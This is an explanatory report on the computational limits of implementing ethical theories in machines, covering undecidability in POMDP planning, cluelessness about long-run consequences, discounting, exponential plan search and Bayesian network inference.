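# Computational limits on implementing ethics: intractability and undecidability arguments

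## What it means to compute an ethical theory

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. The most direct way is to take an existing philosophical theory, write it as a program, and let the program rank the machine's options. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, introduced the project to engineers with the example of driverless trains. The more complex a rail network becomes, the more likely it is that a computer will one day have to choose which track a runaway train takes. They also noticed that the project bears on people, because if nobody can turn a theory into a program, it is fair to wonder how the same theory could be enough to guide a human being.

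Several philosophers and computer scientists think that nobody can fully compute an ethical theory. Their reasons come from the mathematics of computation, not from doubts about whether machines have feelings or free will. Some questions take any computer too long to answer, and for others no program gives the right answer every time. The mathematics is solid, but it is much less clear whether it applies to ethics.

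Two kinds of ethical theory recur in this report. Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences (Baum, *Doing Wrong with Others*, 2025), so several acts can be right if they tie for best. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that an act is moral only if it conforms to moral duties and rules (Stenseke and Balkenius, *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, 2022).

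### From a theory to a problem

A computer cannot run either of those sentences. Someone must first specify exactly what the inputs are and what the output must be, and every argument about the limits of computable ethics depends on that specification.

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, models the simplest case of consequentialism as a problem whose input is a list of *n* possible actions and a function *v* that assigns a numerical moral value to each action's outcome. The output is an action with the highest value. In this form, the problem is easy, because a machine can go down the list, keeping track of the best action so far, and finish after *n* look-ups.

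The problem is easy because whoever supplied *v* had already predicted every outcome and decided what makes an outcome good. If the machine is instead given a description of the world and has to work out the outcomes itself, the problem is different and possibly far harder, even though the theory is the same. The problem also changes if the output has to be a plan of several actions, or if a decent action will do instead of the best one. How hard consequentialism is to compute therefore depends on the version of the problem. Stenseke acknowledges this. He sets aside the general task "do what is moral" as too broad to analyse and works with specific problems already framed in the terms of one theory.

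Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, looks for a single form that fits every ethical theory: given an action *x*, determine whether *x* has moral property *P*. The difficulty depends on *P*, so nobody can prove anything about how hard the problem is until *P* is specified. A short program may be able to test whether an action breaks one of ten listed rules, but it probably couldn't test whether the action leads to more happiness over the rest of history than any alternative.

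The difficulty of computing duties tends to start with defining their terms. In *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008) point out that a robot following Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would have to know whether psychological injury counts. They wrote some moral rules as small logic programs, with exceptions (lying is wrong, but not when it saves a friend's life) and exceptions to the exceptions (self-defence excuses hurting someone, unless the response is out of proportion). The programs reach sensible verdicts because a person has already specified that damage is bad and which motives are acceptable. Lanzarone and Gobbo concluded that ethics hardly seems computable in general, though part of it may be. They mostly doubt whether anyone can put moral concepts into a form that a machine can use, a problem that arises before any theorem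 about computation applies.

The mathematical arguments assume that moral problems have been successfully translated into formal ones. Stenseke defends this assumption by saying that real moral problems contain at least as much information as their simplified versions, so the simplified versions give a reasonable lower bound on the difficulty. This is only partly convincing, because real situations contain more detail but may also contain regularities that make them easier than a formal problem in which the values of outcomes can follow any pattern.

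### Problems that no algorithm solves

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about each member of an infinite set of inputs. For example, "Is this number prime?" can be asked about every whole number.

Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable. Passamonti's example of a decidable problem, identifying the primes between 1 and 1000, is trivially decidable because a program can store a table of the correct answers to any finite set of questions. The same is true of a single moral dilemma, such as whether I may lie to a murderer about where my friend is hiding. If the question has an answer, then either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if no philosopher knows which. Theorems about the limits of algorithms therefore can't show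 that one particular hard case is beyond a machine. They concern general methods meant to handle every case that could arise.

A decision problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. The halting problem is still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". Running a program will eventually confirm that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or never.

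Undecidability rules out only an algorithm that answers correctly on every input. An algorithm may still answer correctly on most inputs, or on all the inputs anyone cares about, and report that it cannot decide the rest.

### Problems that take too long

When some algorithm does solve a problem, computer scientists measure how much work it takes. They count steps instead of seconds, because a machine from the 1960s and a modern one take the same number of steps if they follow the same instructions. Then they ask how the number of steps grows with the size of the input.

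Stenseke explains the point with a salad bar. Suppose you score each ingredient for taste and put everything with a good score in your bowl. You look at each ingredient once, so twice as many ingredients take twice as long. But the salad can turn out badly, because you may love sun-dried tomatoes and love pineapple but find the two together disgusting. To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider combinations, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them. If any untried combination could be the best, you have to try them all.

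The table compares a method that needs *n*³ checks with one that needs 2ⁿ, on a machine that makes a billion checks a second.

| Ingredients (*n*) | Time for *n*³ checks | Time for 2ⁿ checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 216 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

(Stenseke's figure of "37 billion years" for sixty ingredients is a slip.) Faster hardware barely helps with the right-hand column, since a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time. The arithmetic is the same for actions that an agent could either take or not take.

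This is why the line is drawn at polynomials, expressions such as *n*, *n*² or *n*³ that raise the input size to a fixed power. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size. P is the class of tractable decision problems.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a solution that a machine can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. One example is deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total. Finding the right numbers may take a long search, but checking them only takes addition. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Finding the best option can be NP-hard too, although it is not a yes-or-no problem,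 because anyone who can find the best option can also tell whether any option reaches a given score.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that no NP-hard problem is tractable. Nobody has proved this, and Stenseke assumes it. Even if it is true, some NP-hard problems may take far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, since a running time can grow faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. There is also no upper limit on how hard an NP-hard problem can be. For example, the halting problem is NP-hard, and no algorithm can solve it.

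PSPACE is the class of decision problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A program can reuse memory but not time, so a problem in PSPACE may take exponentially long to solve. Stenseke notes that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in the class.

Nearly all of these are worst-case results, which concern the hardest inputs of each size, and those may be rare in practice. Small inputs may also be manageable. Five ingredients make only 31 salads, few enough to try them all. Membership in P doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm either, since one that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is too slow to be useful.

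### Lacking facts, lacking time and lacking a method

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs and doesn't know whether the patient is allergic to one of them. A blood test might help, but more computing won't. Now suppose the doctor has every relevant fact, but working out the best treatment would take a month and the patient has an hour. A faster machine or a cleverer method could help, or the doctor could settle for a treatment that is merely good. Finally, suppose the hospital has all the facts and no deadline, and wants a program that correctly answers some undecidable question for every possible patient. No amount of testing or time will produce that program, so the hospital must either narrow the range of cases or accept a program that sometimes gives no answer or a wrong one.

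Intractability, uncomputability and missing information are separate limits with separate remedies, but the literature on machine ethics has often conflated them. Allen and colleagues wrote that key ethical principles appear to be computationally intractable, and therefore beyond the limits of effective computation, because any action has essentially limitless consequences. "Intractable" means that a computation would take too long, whereas "beyond the limits of effective computation" sounds like a claim that no algorithm exists. Limitless consequences could cause either problem, and they also make it hopeless to collect all the facts.

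In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a later interview, Allen (2010) was more careful, saying that there isn't enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action "even if one had perfect information". This claim concerns only the shortage of time. But the same interview also contains the phrase "computational black hole", for rules that would require an agent to gather and process an impossible amount of information, which again combines the shortage of time with the shortage of information.

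Passamonti's essay contains the most consequential mix-up, between undecidability and intractability. It starts from the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, and concludes that moral reasoning is "computationally intractable" for certain machines. It then presents this as the same conclusion that Stenseke had drawn from the number of possible combinations of choices. But an algorithm can solve a problem with exponentially many combinations if it has enough time, whereas no amount of time is enough if the halting problem really does arise in moral reasoning.

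Even Stenseke, who defines the terms correctly, once mistakenly calls a problem "undecidable" for consequentialists when its description contains obligations but nothing about outcomes. The problem lacks information, and adding the outcomes to the input may remove the difficulty.

### The question since 1995

The philosopher James Moor asked "Is Ethics Computable?" in the title of a 1995 article. He later wrote in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that robots may someday be good ethical decision-makers, at least in limited situations. The 2006 remark about limitless consequences refers to "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in 2000. Allen, a philosopher of science and of mind who had taken graduate courses in artificial intelligence, recalled beginning that work with the technical question of whether theories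 such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed.

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds 2005) was an early attempt to measure how much computation ethical theories require. It states a condition that an act must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analyses how long it takes to meet each one. Hedonism took the least time, and the other two fell into equivalent complexity classes. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, both of those theories need exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with a 2020 analysis by Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, in which two duty-based tests of a plan take time proportional to the size of the input, while the test for utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is PSPACE-complete.

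Stenseke and Balkenius call these results conflicting. The results for consequentialism need not conflict, because any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time. The results for duties disagree, since following them requires exponential computation in one analysis and almost none in the other, probably because the two teams formalized "deontology" as different problems.

Later work drew broader conclusions. Brundage, in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), argued that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more probable but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Stenseke examined consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. Both conclusions are about perfection, so neither rules out a machine that behaves well nearly all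 the time.

This literature relies mainly on three arguments. First, judging acts by their consequences would require predicting their effects indefinitely, then searching through more courses of action than any machine could examine. Second, some moral questions, including whether a given program will behave ethically, contain the halting problem, so no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Third, deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, becomes hard or impossible to compute with once it can express the moral rules that people actually hold.

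## Predicting consequences without a time limit

The argument from limitless consequences is short enough to write out in full.

1. Whether an act is right depends on all of its consequences.
2. Those consequences have no last date.
3. No agent can compute consequences that go on for ever.
4. Therefore no agent, human or machine, can implement act consequentialism.

The opening premise is nearly the definition of act consequentialism, but "consequences" could mean what will actually happen or what the agent has reason to expect, and the difference matters a great deal. The premise about dates could be false, but a last date billions of years away would not help anyone trying to plan.

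The premise about computing is the weak one, because it doesn't follow from there being no last date. A simple formula gives the sum of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … without adding the terms one by one. Even an agent that will act for ever can sometimes find its best plan quickly. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) note in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that efficient methods exist when the agent always sees which state the world is in. The argument therefore needs some further obstacle. Philosophers have mostly pointed to how little anyone knows about the distant future. Computer scientists have a theorem that applies when the agent can't see the true state of the world.

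### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. After eight rounds, 0.3 becomes 0.8, while 0.301 becomes 0.056. The gap doubles every round, so an error of one part in a billion makes the forecast useless after about thirty rounds, and a measurement a thousand times as accurate extends it by only about ten more.

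The arithmetic is trivial, though. Someone who knew the starting number exactly could run the rule for a million rounds on a laptop. Chaos makes predictions fail for lack of facts, so it lends no support to Allen's claim about the shortage of time. (That claim may be true for a duller reason, the sheer size of the world.)

### The cluelessness objection

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialism can't guide us because we know too little about the future. An act is identity-affecting if it changes who will come to exist, as killings and conceptions plainly do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), Lenman argued that such acts, and the acts that lead up to them, normally have enormous effects that are impossible to trace. Many of the most serious acts are identity-affecting,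 and a great many trivial acts lead up to identity-affecting ones. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) shows that even a trivial act, such as stopping on your way home to help an old woman across the road, can change who is born. You both reach every later point of your journeys at slightly different times, and you delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, lives a different life and has different descendants.

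G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on your stop will grow with each generation. The unforeseeable good and bad effects also cancel out only in part. Suppose the help is worth 1 unit and your stop has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, their sum will differ from zero by about 80. That is less than 1% of 10,000, which may be why full cancellation sounds plausible, but it is 80 times the value of the help. The probability that helping turns out better than walking on is only 50.4%.

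### Expected consequences

The usual response is to judge acts by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the example, each unforeseeable effect has an expected value of zero, so the expected advantage of helping is still exactly 1, however many such effects there are.

Greaves argues that real unforeseeable effects behave in the same way. A story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century is no more plausible than one in which walking past her does. If you give both stories the same probability, they cancel out when you compare the two acts. You need only the difference between the acts' expected values, not the expected value of each, which would involve the whole future of the world. A program can therefore leave out any effect that is equally likely either way.

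Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. This rule gives contradictory answers if you apply it without restriction. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the probability of red is ½, but if you divide them into ten colours, it is 1/10. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false, but points out that anyone who rejected every version of it would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice, since the statistics used in medical trials depend on some such assumption. Nobody has worked out the correct restriction. Still, the two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so it is hard to see what could justify treating one as more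 probable than the other.

Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers a statistical reason for optimism about patterns of action. The coin-flip model suggests how this could work. If each coin is tilted to come up +1 with a probability of 50.5%, the tilt adds 100 on average over 10,000 flips, which is roughly equal to the usual scatter. Over a million flips it adds 10,000, about ten times the scatter. A habit with a small but steady tendency to do good will very probably do good overall, provided that the tendency is real.

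Two other replies treat consequentialism as a standard of rightness and not as a method for choosing, so they defend the theory without helping a programmer implement it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that the objection should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's article, adds that the question of what fundamentally matters comes before the question of whether anyone can reliably track it.

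### Evidence that points both ways

Greaves thinks expected value solves the problem of "simple" cluelessness, the kind in the story of the old woman, but not of "complex" cluelessness. The complex kind arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

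Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators ranked highly because its bednets prevent deaths among children under five. Saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through the birth rate, and outside funding may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the children, and there are reasonable arguments that they are good and that they are bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so they do not cancel out.

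*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is at least less sharp than the examples suggest. Helping an old woman across the road may also sustain a custom of helping strangers, which would be a systematic effect in a particular direction.

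A faster computer wouldn't settle any of this, but whether a program fails here depends on what we want from it. Greaves explores representing an agent's uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. These functions may disagree about which act has the highest expected value. In that case, a liberal rule permits any act that no single rival beats on every function. A restrictive rule permits only acts that no rival beats on any function, which may leave nothing permitted. On the account Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate which acts are permitted. A program could apply any of these rules to a finite list of functions and would sometimes report no verdict, which is the correct output if the indeterminacy account is right.

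It is also unclear how serious the problem is. Greaves points out that choosing a job or a degree course has the same structure, and most people make such choices without much anguish.

### Planning without seeing the whole situation

Even if someone has settled on a probability for everything, the agent still has to turn those probabilities into a plan. The theorem is about this planning problem in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that can't see the whole situation.

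A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and signals. At each step the agent picks an action, which together with the current state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the signal the agent receives. The state and action also determine a reward, a number that measures how well things went. For a health agency fighting malaria, the state is the true level of infection and the mosquitoes' resistance, the actions are handing out nets, spraying or waiting, the signals are reports from clinics, and the reward is how well people fare that month. The agency never sees the state, so it can only assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities after each report. A strategy is a rule that picks the next action based on all earlier actions and signals.

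When a strategy's rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, … never end, the agent can score it by their total, their long-run average, or the discounted sum *r*₀ + *gr*₁ + *g*²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Because the outcomes are random, the agent uses the expected score.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and target, whether some strategy scores above the target. Their proof appeared in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, a conference paper that preceded their 2003 journal article. The result covers all three ways of scoring, and also the task of avoiding certain states forever. Stenseke lists partially observable environments among his reasons for thinking that perfect moral machines are impossible.

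Madani and colleagues added that their results apply to approximation as well. That is right for totals and averages but too broad for discounted sums, as Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, make clear. For expected scores, the position is this:

| Score | Can an algorithm tell whether some strategy beats a target? | Can an algorithm approximate the best score? |
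|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Total over an endless future | No | No |
| Long-run average | No | No |
| Discounted sum over an endless future | No | Yes, to any precision |

### Why no algorithm exists

The proof starts with an agent that receives no information and has to commit to a list of actions in advance. Computer scientists study the same situation as a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols, moves between states at random as it reads, and then accepts or rejects the string. If the symbols are actions and acceptance is success, asking whether any string has more than a given chance of acceptance is the same as asking whether any plan has more than a given chance of success.

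In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) connects that question to the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable word puzzle. Given pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (bc, c), the task is to put pairs in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the left-hand words and the right-hand words spell the same string. Putting (a, ab) before (bc, c) works, because both sides spell "abc".

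Rote writes the words as strings of digits and builds the machine so that each action adds one pair of words to two growing decimals, 0.*v* and 0.*w*, which the probabilities encode. The chance of success is above the cut-off exactly when

10⁻²ⁿ/99 − (0.*v* − 0.*w*)² > 0,

where *n* is the number of digits in *v*. If the two strings match, the square vanishes and a tiny positive number remains. If they differ anywhere, the square outweighs the other term. An algorithm that could always tell whether a good enough plan exists could therefore solve every such word puzzle, and no algorithm can do that.

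Seven states are enough for this. Rote even keeps the machine fixed and varies only the probabilities of its starting states. The difficulty thus comes from having infinitely many plans to consider and has little to do with how complicated the world is.

In this version, the result depends on tiny differences. Two matching strings of twenty digits exceed the cut-off by less than 10⁻⁴¹. But Rote also describes constructions that avoid this weakness. With fifteen states, no algorithm can always tell whether some plans succeed with a probability as close to 1 as you like or every plan fails at least 99% of the time. So in general, no algorithm can even roughly estimate the best achievable chance of success.

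### Which agents and worlds escape

These results concern POMDPs in general, but some restricted cases are decidable. An agent whose choice depends only on its latest observation has finitely many strategies to compare. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that this agent's planning problem is NP-hard but decidable, even without a time limit.

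An agent with more memory can do better. According to Asadi and colleagues, strategies with finite memory can always come arbitrarily close to the best long-run average. An agent that kept trying larger memories would therefore eventually have a nearly optimal strategy, but it couldn't be sure when it had reached one.

Asadi and colleagues study POMDPs in which, whenever the world enters a state, there is some chance of a signal that identifies the state for certain. An algorithm can also approximate the best long-run average in all of these, though the time it needs may grow exponentially. In *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024) found a class in which approximation is possible even though the agent observes nothing, but the exact question remains undecidable. Roughly, a process is ergodic if its starting point stops mattering in the long run.

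A moralist probably shouldn't score the future by its long-run average, either. Any finite stretch of time contributes nothing to that average, so a century of famine followed by endless prosperity scores the same as prosperity throughout. Undiscounted totals can't rank one future above another if both go tolerably well for ever, because both totals are infinite. But the theorem doesn't depend on using these measures. Madani and colleagues also proved it for staying out of a terrible state for ever, which is a sensible moral aim.

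### Discounting and the cut-off date

Discounted sums behave much better. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the agent ignores everything after the first *H* steps, the most it can overlook is

*g*ᴴ + *g*ᴴ⁺¹ + *g*ᴴ⁺² + … = *g*ᴴ/(1 − *g*).

With *g* = 0.99, the highest possible score is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Ignoring everything after the first 459 steps changes the score by at most 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.992. Getting the error below 0.01 instead of 1 takes 917 steps, about twice as many. An agent that follows the best endless plan for the first 459 steps and then acts arbitrarily scores at most about 0.992 points less than if it had followed the whole plan.

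Latha and colleagues use this bound to show that an algorithm can approximate the best discounted score to any precision. The exact question remains undecidable. An algorithm can keep lengthening the horizon to confine the best score to an ever narrower interval. If the best score differs from the target, the interval eventually lies entirely on one side of the target, and the algorithm can answer. If the two are equal, it runs forever. This limit hardly matters, because an agent has no need to know whether its best score is 50 or very slightly more.

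Finding the best plan for 459 steps may still take far too long, but that difficulty comes from limited computing time, not from an endless future.

In ethics, however, *g* would be a weight on people's welfare. If a step is a year and *g* = 0.99, one person's suffering today counts as much as the same suffering of 23,000 people a thousand years from now. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. Pain is just as bad if it happens later, and someone's date of birth seems as poor a reason for caring less about them as their place of birth. It is reasonable to discount money, since future people may be richer and gain less from an extra pound, and to discount benefits that may never arrive. But these reasons concern how much welfare a benefit will produce or how likely it is, so they don't justify giving less weight to equal welfare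 that is equally certain.

### The bound without discounting

With *g* = 1, the formula gives 1/0, so it provides no bound. Even if the world were certain to end after a million steps, ignoring everything after the first 459 could lose 999,541 points out of a million.

The risk of extinction can play a role like that of a discount factor without favouring the present. If each year carries at least a 1% chance that everything ends, whatever the agent does, then the chance that anyone is alive in *t* years is at most 0.99ᵗ. The 459-year horizon then applies to the expected total, with everyone's welfare counted equally. The length of the horizon depends heavily on the risk. At 1 in 100,000 a year, an agent would have to look about 460,000 years ahead to come within 1% of the highest possible score. If the risk keeps falling, there may be no horizon. For example, if the chance of extinction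 is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, humanity has an even chance of surviving for ever. The expected total is then infinite if every year of survival is worth at least some fixed positive amount. An agent that can reduce the risk lengthens its own horizon by doing so.

Ergodic processes offer another substitute. Greaves is right that the actual effects of helping the old woman don't fade, but the difference it makes to the probabilities of later states might. In an ergodic process, two acts can lead to permanently different histories even though the probabilities of states in the distant future are almost the same after either act. If each step multiplies the gap between the two sets of probabilities by at most *g*, and the agent follows the same strategy after either act, the earlier formula applies again, and the acts can differ by at most *g*ᴴ/(1 −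 *g*) in total expected reward after step *H*. This applies the ripples-on-a-pond idea to probabilities instead of events, and it counts every later person in full.

Ergodicity fails when acts are irreversible. Asadi and colleagues give a simple example of a world with two states and no way out of either. One state gives a reward of 0 at every step and the other a reward of 1, so an act that determines which state the world ends up in makes a difference of 1 at every step, forever. Human extinction would be permanent in this way, and perhaps so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Any cut-off date would leave out part of what is at stake in such a choice, though the choice is easy if the agent knows which state each act leads to.

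## The cost of finding the best course of action

An agent that knows the exact consequences of every act may still be unable to find the best course of action, because acts can be combined in many ways. Suppose a coordinator in a flooded town can evacuate the hospital, open a shelter, close the bridge or cut the power. The emergency will end within a day, so she doesn't have to consider an endless future. She also has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the value of any plan she asks about. Her only remaining difficulty is the number of plans she has to ask about.

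Stenseke makes this problem harder in stages. The coordinator needs *n* questions to pick one action from *n*. If the oracle reports several values separately, such as lives saved and fairness, and she adds them up, she needs *n* questions per value. If she can take one or two actions, she has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 plans to ask about, or *n*² if the order of the actions matters. With fifty actions, that makes 1,275 or 2,500 questions, which a computer can handle easily.

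Then he lets a plan contain any number of different actions. This is the salad problem again, with 2ⁿ − 1 plans, or 15 for the coordinator's four actions. But order often matters. Cutting the power before evacuating the hospital, rather than after, could kill patients on ventilators. If each order counts as a separate plan, four actions make 64 plans: 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. In general the number is *e* × *n*! − 1, rounded down, where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

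| Actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 3.6 trillion |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 billion billion |

Answering the number of questions in the last entry would take about 210 years at a billion questions a second. Stenseke adds that real situations can be worse, since an agent may be able to repeat actions, and the flood keeps rising while she thinks.

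### Where the exponential cost comes from

Could the coordinator skip some of the plans? Not if the value function can give any plan any value, as Stenseke allows, because a plan she hasn't asked about could always be the best. Guessing doesn't help much either. If she asks about a random half of the plans, she has an even chance of missing the best one. (A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of questions, but that is still exponential.)

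For an arbitrary value function, the difficulty doesn't depend on whether P differs from NP, so Stenseke is mistaken to say that it arises partly because they probably differ. Even if P equals NP, the coordinator would still have to ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions, because she would lack the answers however fast she could process them. If she had all the answers in a table, the problem would technically be tractable, since running through a table takes time proportional to its length, but the table would contain 2ⁿ − 1 answers.

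Nobody's values look like that table, though. A person who can explain what makes a plan good has a much shorter description in mind. For example, each action might have a score of its own, with an adjustment for each pair of actions that help or hinder each other:

value of a plan = sum of the scores of its actions + sum of the adjustments for its pairs.

For fifty actions, this takes 1,275 numbers instead of about a million billion. The coordinator can get them all by asking the oracle 1,275 questions, one about each action alone and one about each pair. The adjustment for a pair is the pair's value minus the two actions' separate scores. With these numbers she has complete information, and finding the best plan is purely a matter of calculation.

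The calculation is NP-hard even when every action scores 1 and every clashing pair changes the total by −2. Dropping one of two clashing actions then always improves a plan, because it subtracts 1 from the total and removes a penalty of at least 2. The best plan is therefore the largest set of actions with no clashes, and finding such a set is a standard NP-hard problem. A fast method exists if P equals NP, but otherwise no method is fast on every input.

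Algorithms that are not fast can still differ widely in running time. 3-SAT is the NP-hard problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Until October 2026, most researchers also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

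The improvement is tiny. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), and √log *n* is only about 4 for a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. So the discovery won't help a coordinator with fifty actions. It does show that refuting the claim that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time need not settle whether P equals NP.

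### Working out the probabilities

Real agents have no oracle, so they have to work out how likely each outcome is. This can be hard even if they know every probability that goes into the calculation.

Stenseke's example is a Bayesian network with eight yes-or-no variables, drawn as a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables it directly depends on. A public holiday affects whether at least two operators are on duty at a train station. The holiday, the rain and the staffing affect whether the operators are stressed. Staffing and stress affect whether there is a runaway trolley, which affects whether somebody pulls a lever. The lever affects whether the trolley is heading for five people and whether it is heading for one.

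A complete description of eight yes-or-no variables needs 255 probabilities without the arrows but 22 with them, because each variable then needs probabilities only for the combinations of values that its direct causes can take.

In this network, the danger to the five people depends only on the lever, so they are in equal danger whether or not there is a trolley. Adding arrows from the trolley to both dangers fixes this and brings the total to 26. A machine deciding whether to pull the lever must also treat the lever's position as a choice, not as evidence about the trolley. People mostly pull such levers when a trolley is coming, so learning that somebody else pulled it makes a runaway trolley more likely, but pulling it yourself does not. The usual remedy is to delete the arrow into the lever and set its position directly. The machine then calculates both dangers for each position and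 picks the position with fewer expected deaths. The expected number of deaths is five times the probability of hitting the five plus the probability of hitting the one.

The five variables upstream of the lever have 32 combinations, so a machine could check them all. It couldn't check every combination of a hundred upstream variables, but it may not have to.

In one simple chain, rain causes stress among trolley operators, and stress causes runaway trolleys. If the chance of rain is 30%, and the operators are stressed on 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, the overall chance of stress is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a trolley runs away on 1% of stressful days and 0.1% of calm ones, the chance of a runaway is 0.32 × 0.01 + 0.68 × 0.001, or about 0.39%. The second calculation uses the chance of stress but not the chance of rain. In any chain, the probabilities for one variable are enough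 to calculate those for the next, so a machine can discard earlier results as it goes. A chain of *n* variables with *v* possible values each takes about *nv*² steps. A hundred yes-or-no variables therefore take about 400 steps, although they have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The holiday affects stress both directly and through the number of operators, so the trolley network contains a loop and isn't a chain. In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper studied a method for networks with loops. The machine fixes the values of a few variables to cut every loop, does the easy calculation that remains, and repeats it for each combination of the fixed values. In the trolley network, one variable is enough. The machine calculates once assuming at least two operators are on duty and once assuming fewer are, then averages the results, weighted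 by the probability of each case. But fixing *k* variables takes 2ᵏ rounds, and Suermondt and Cooper showed that choosing the best variables to fix is NP-hard. They offered a quick method that finds a small set, though not necessarily the best one.

Treewidth is a more general measure of tangledness, and it is low for networks that are nearly trees. With yes-or-no variables, exact calculation takes roughly *n* × 2ʷ steps for a network of *n* variables and treewidth *w*. For a thousand variables, that is about 8,000 steps if the treewidth is 3 and about a billion billion if it is 50.

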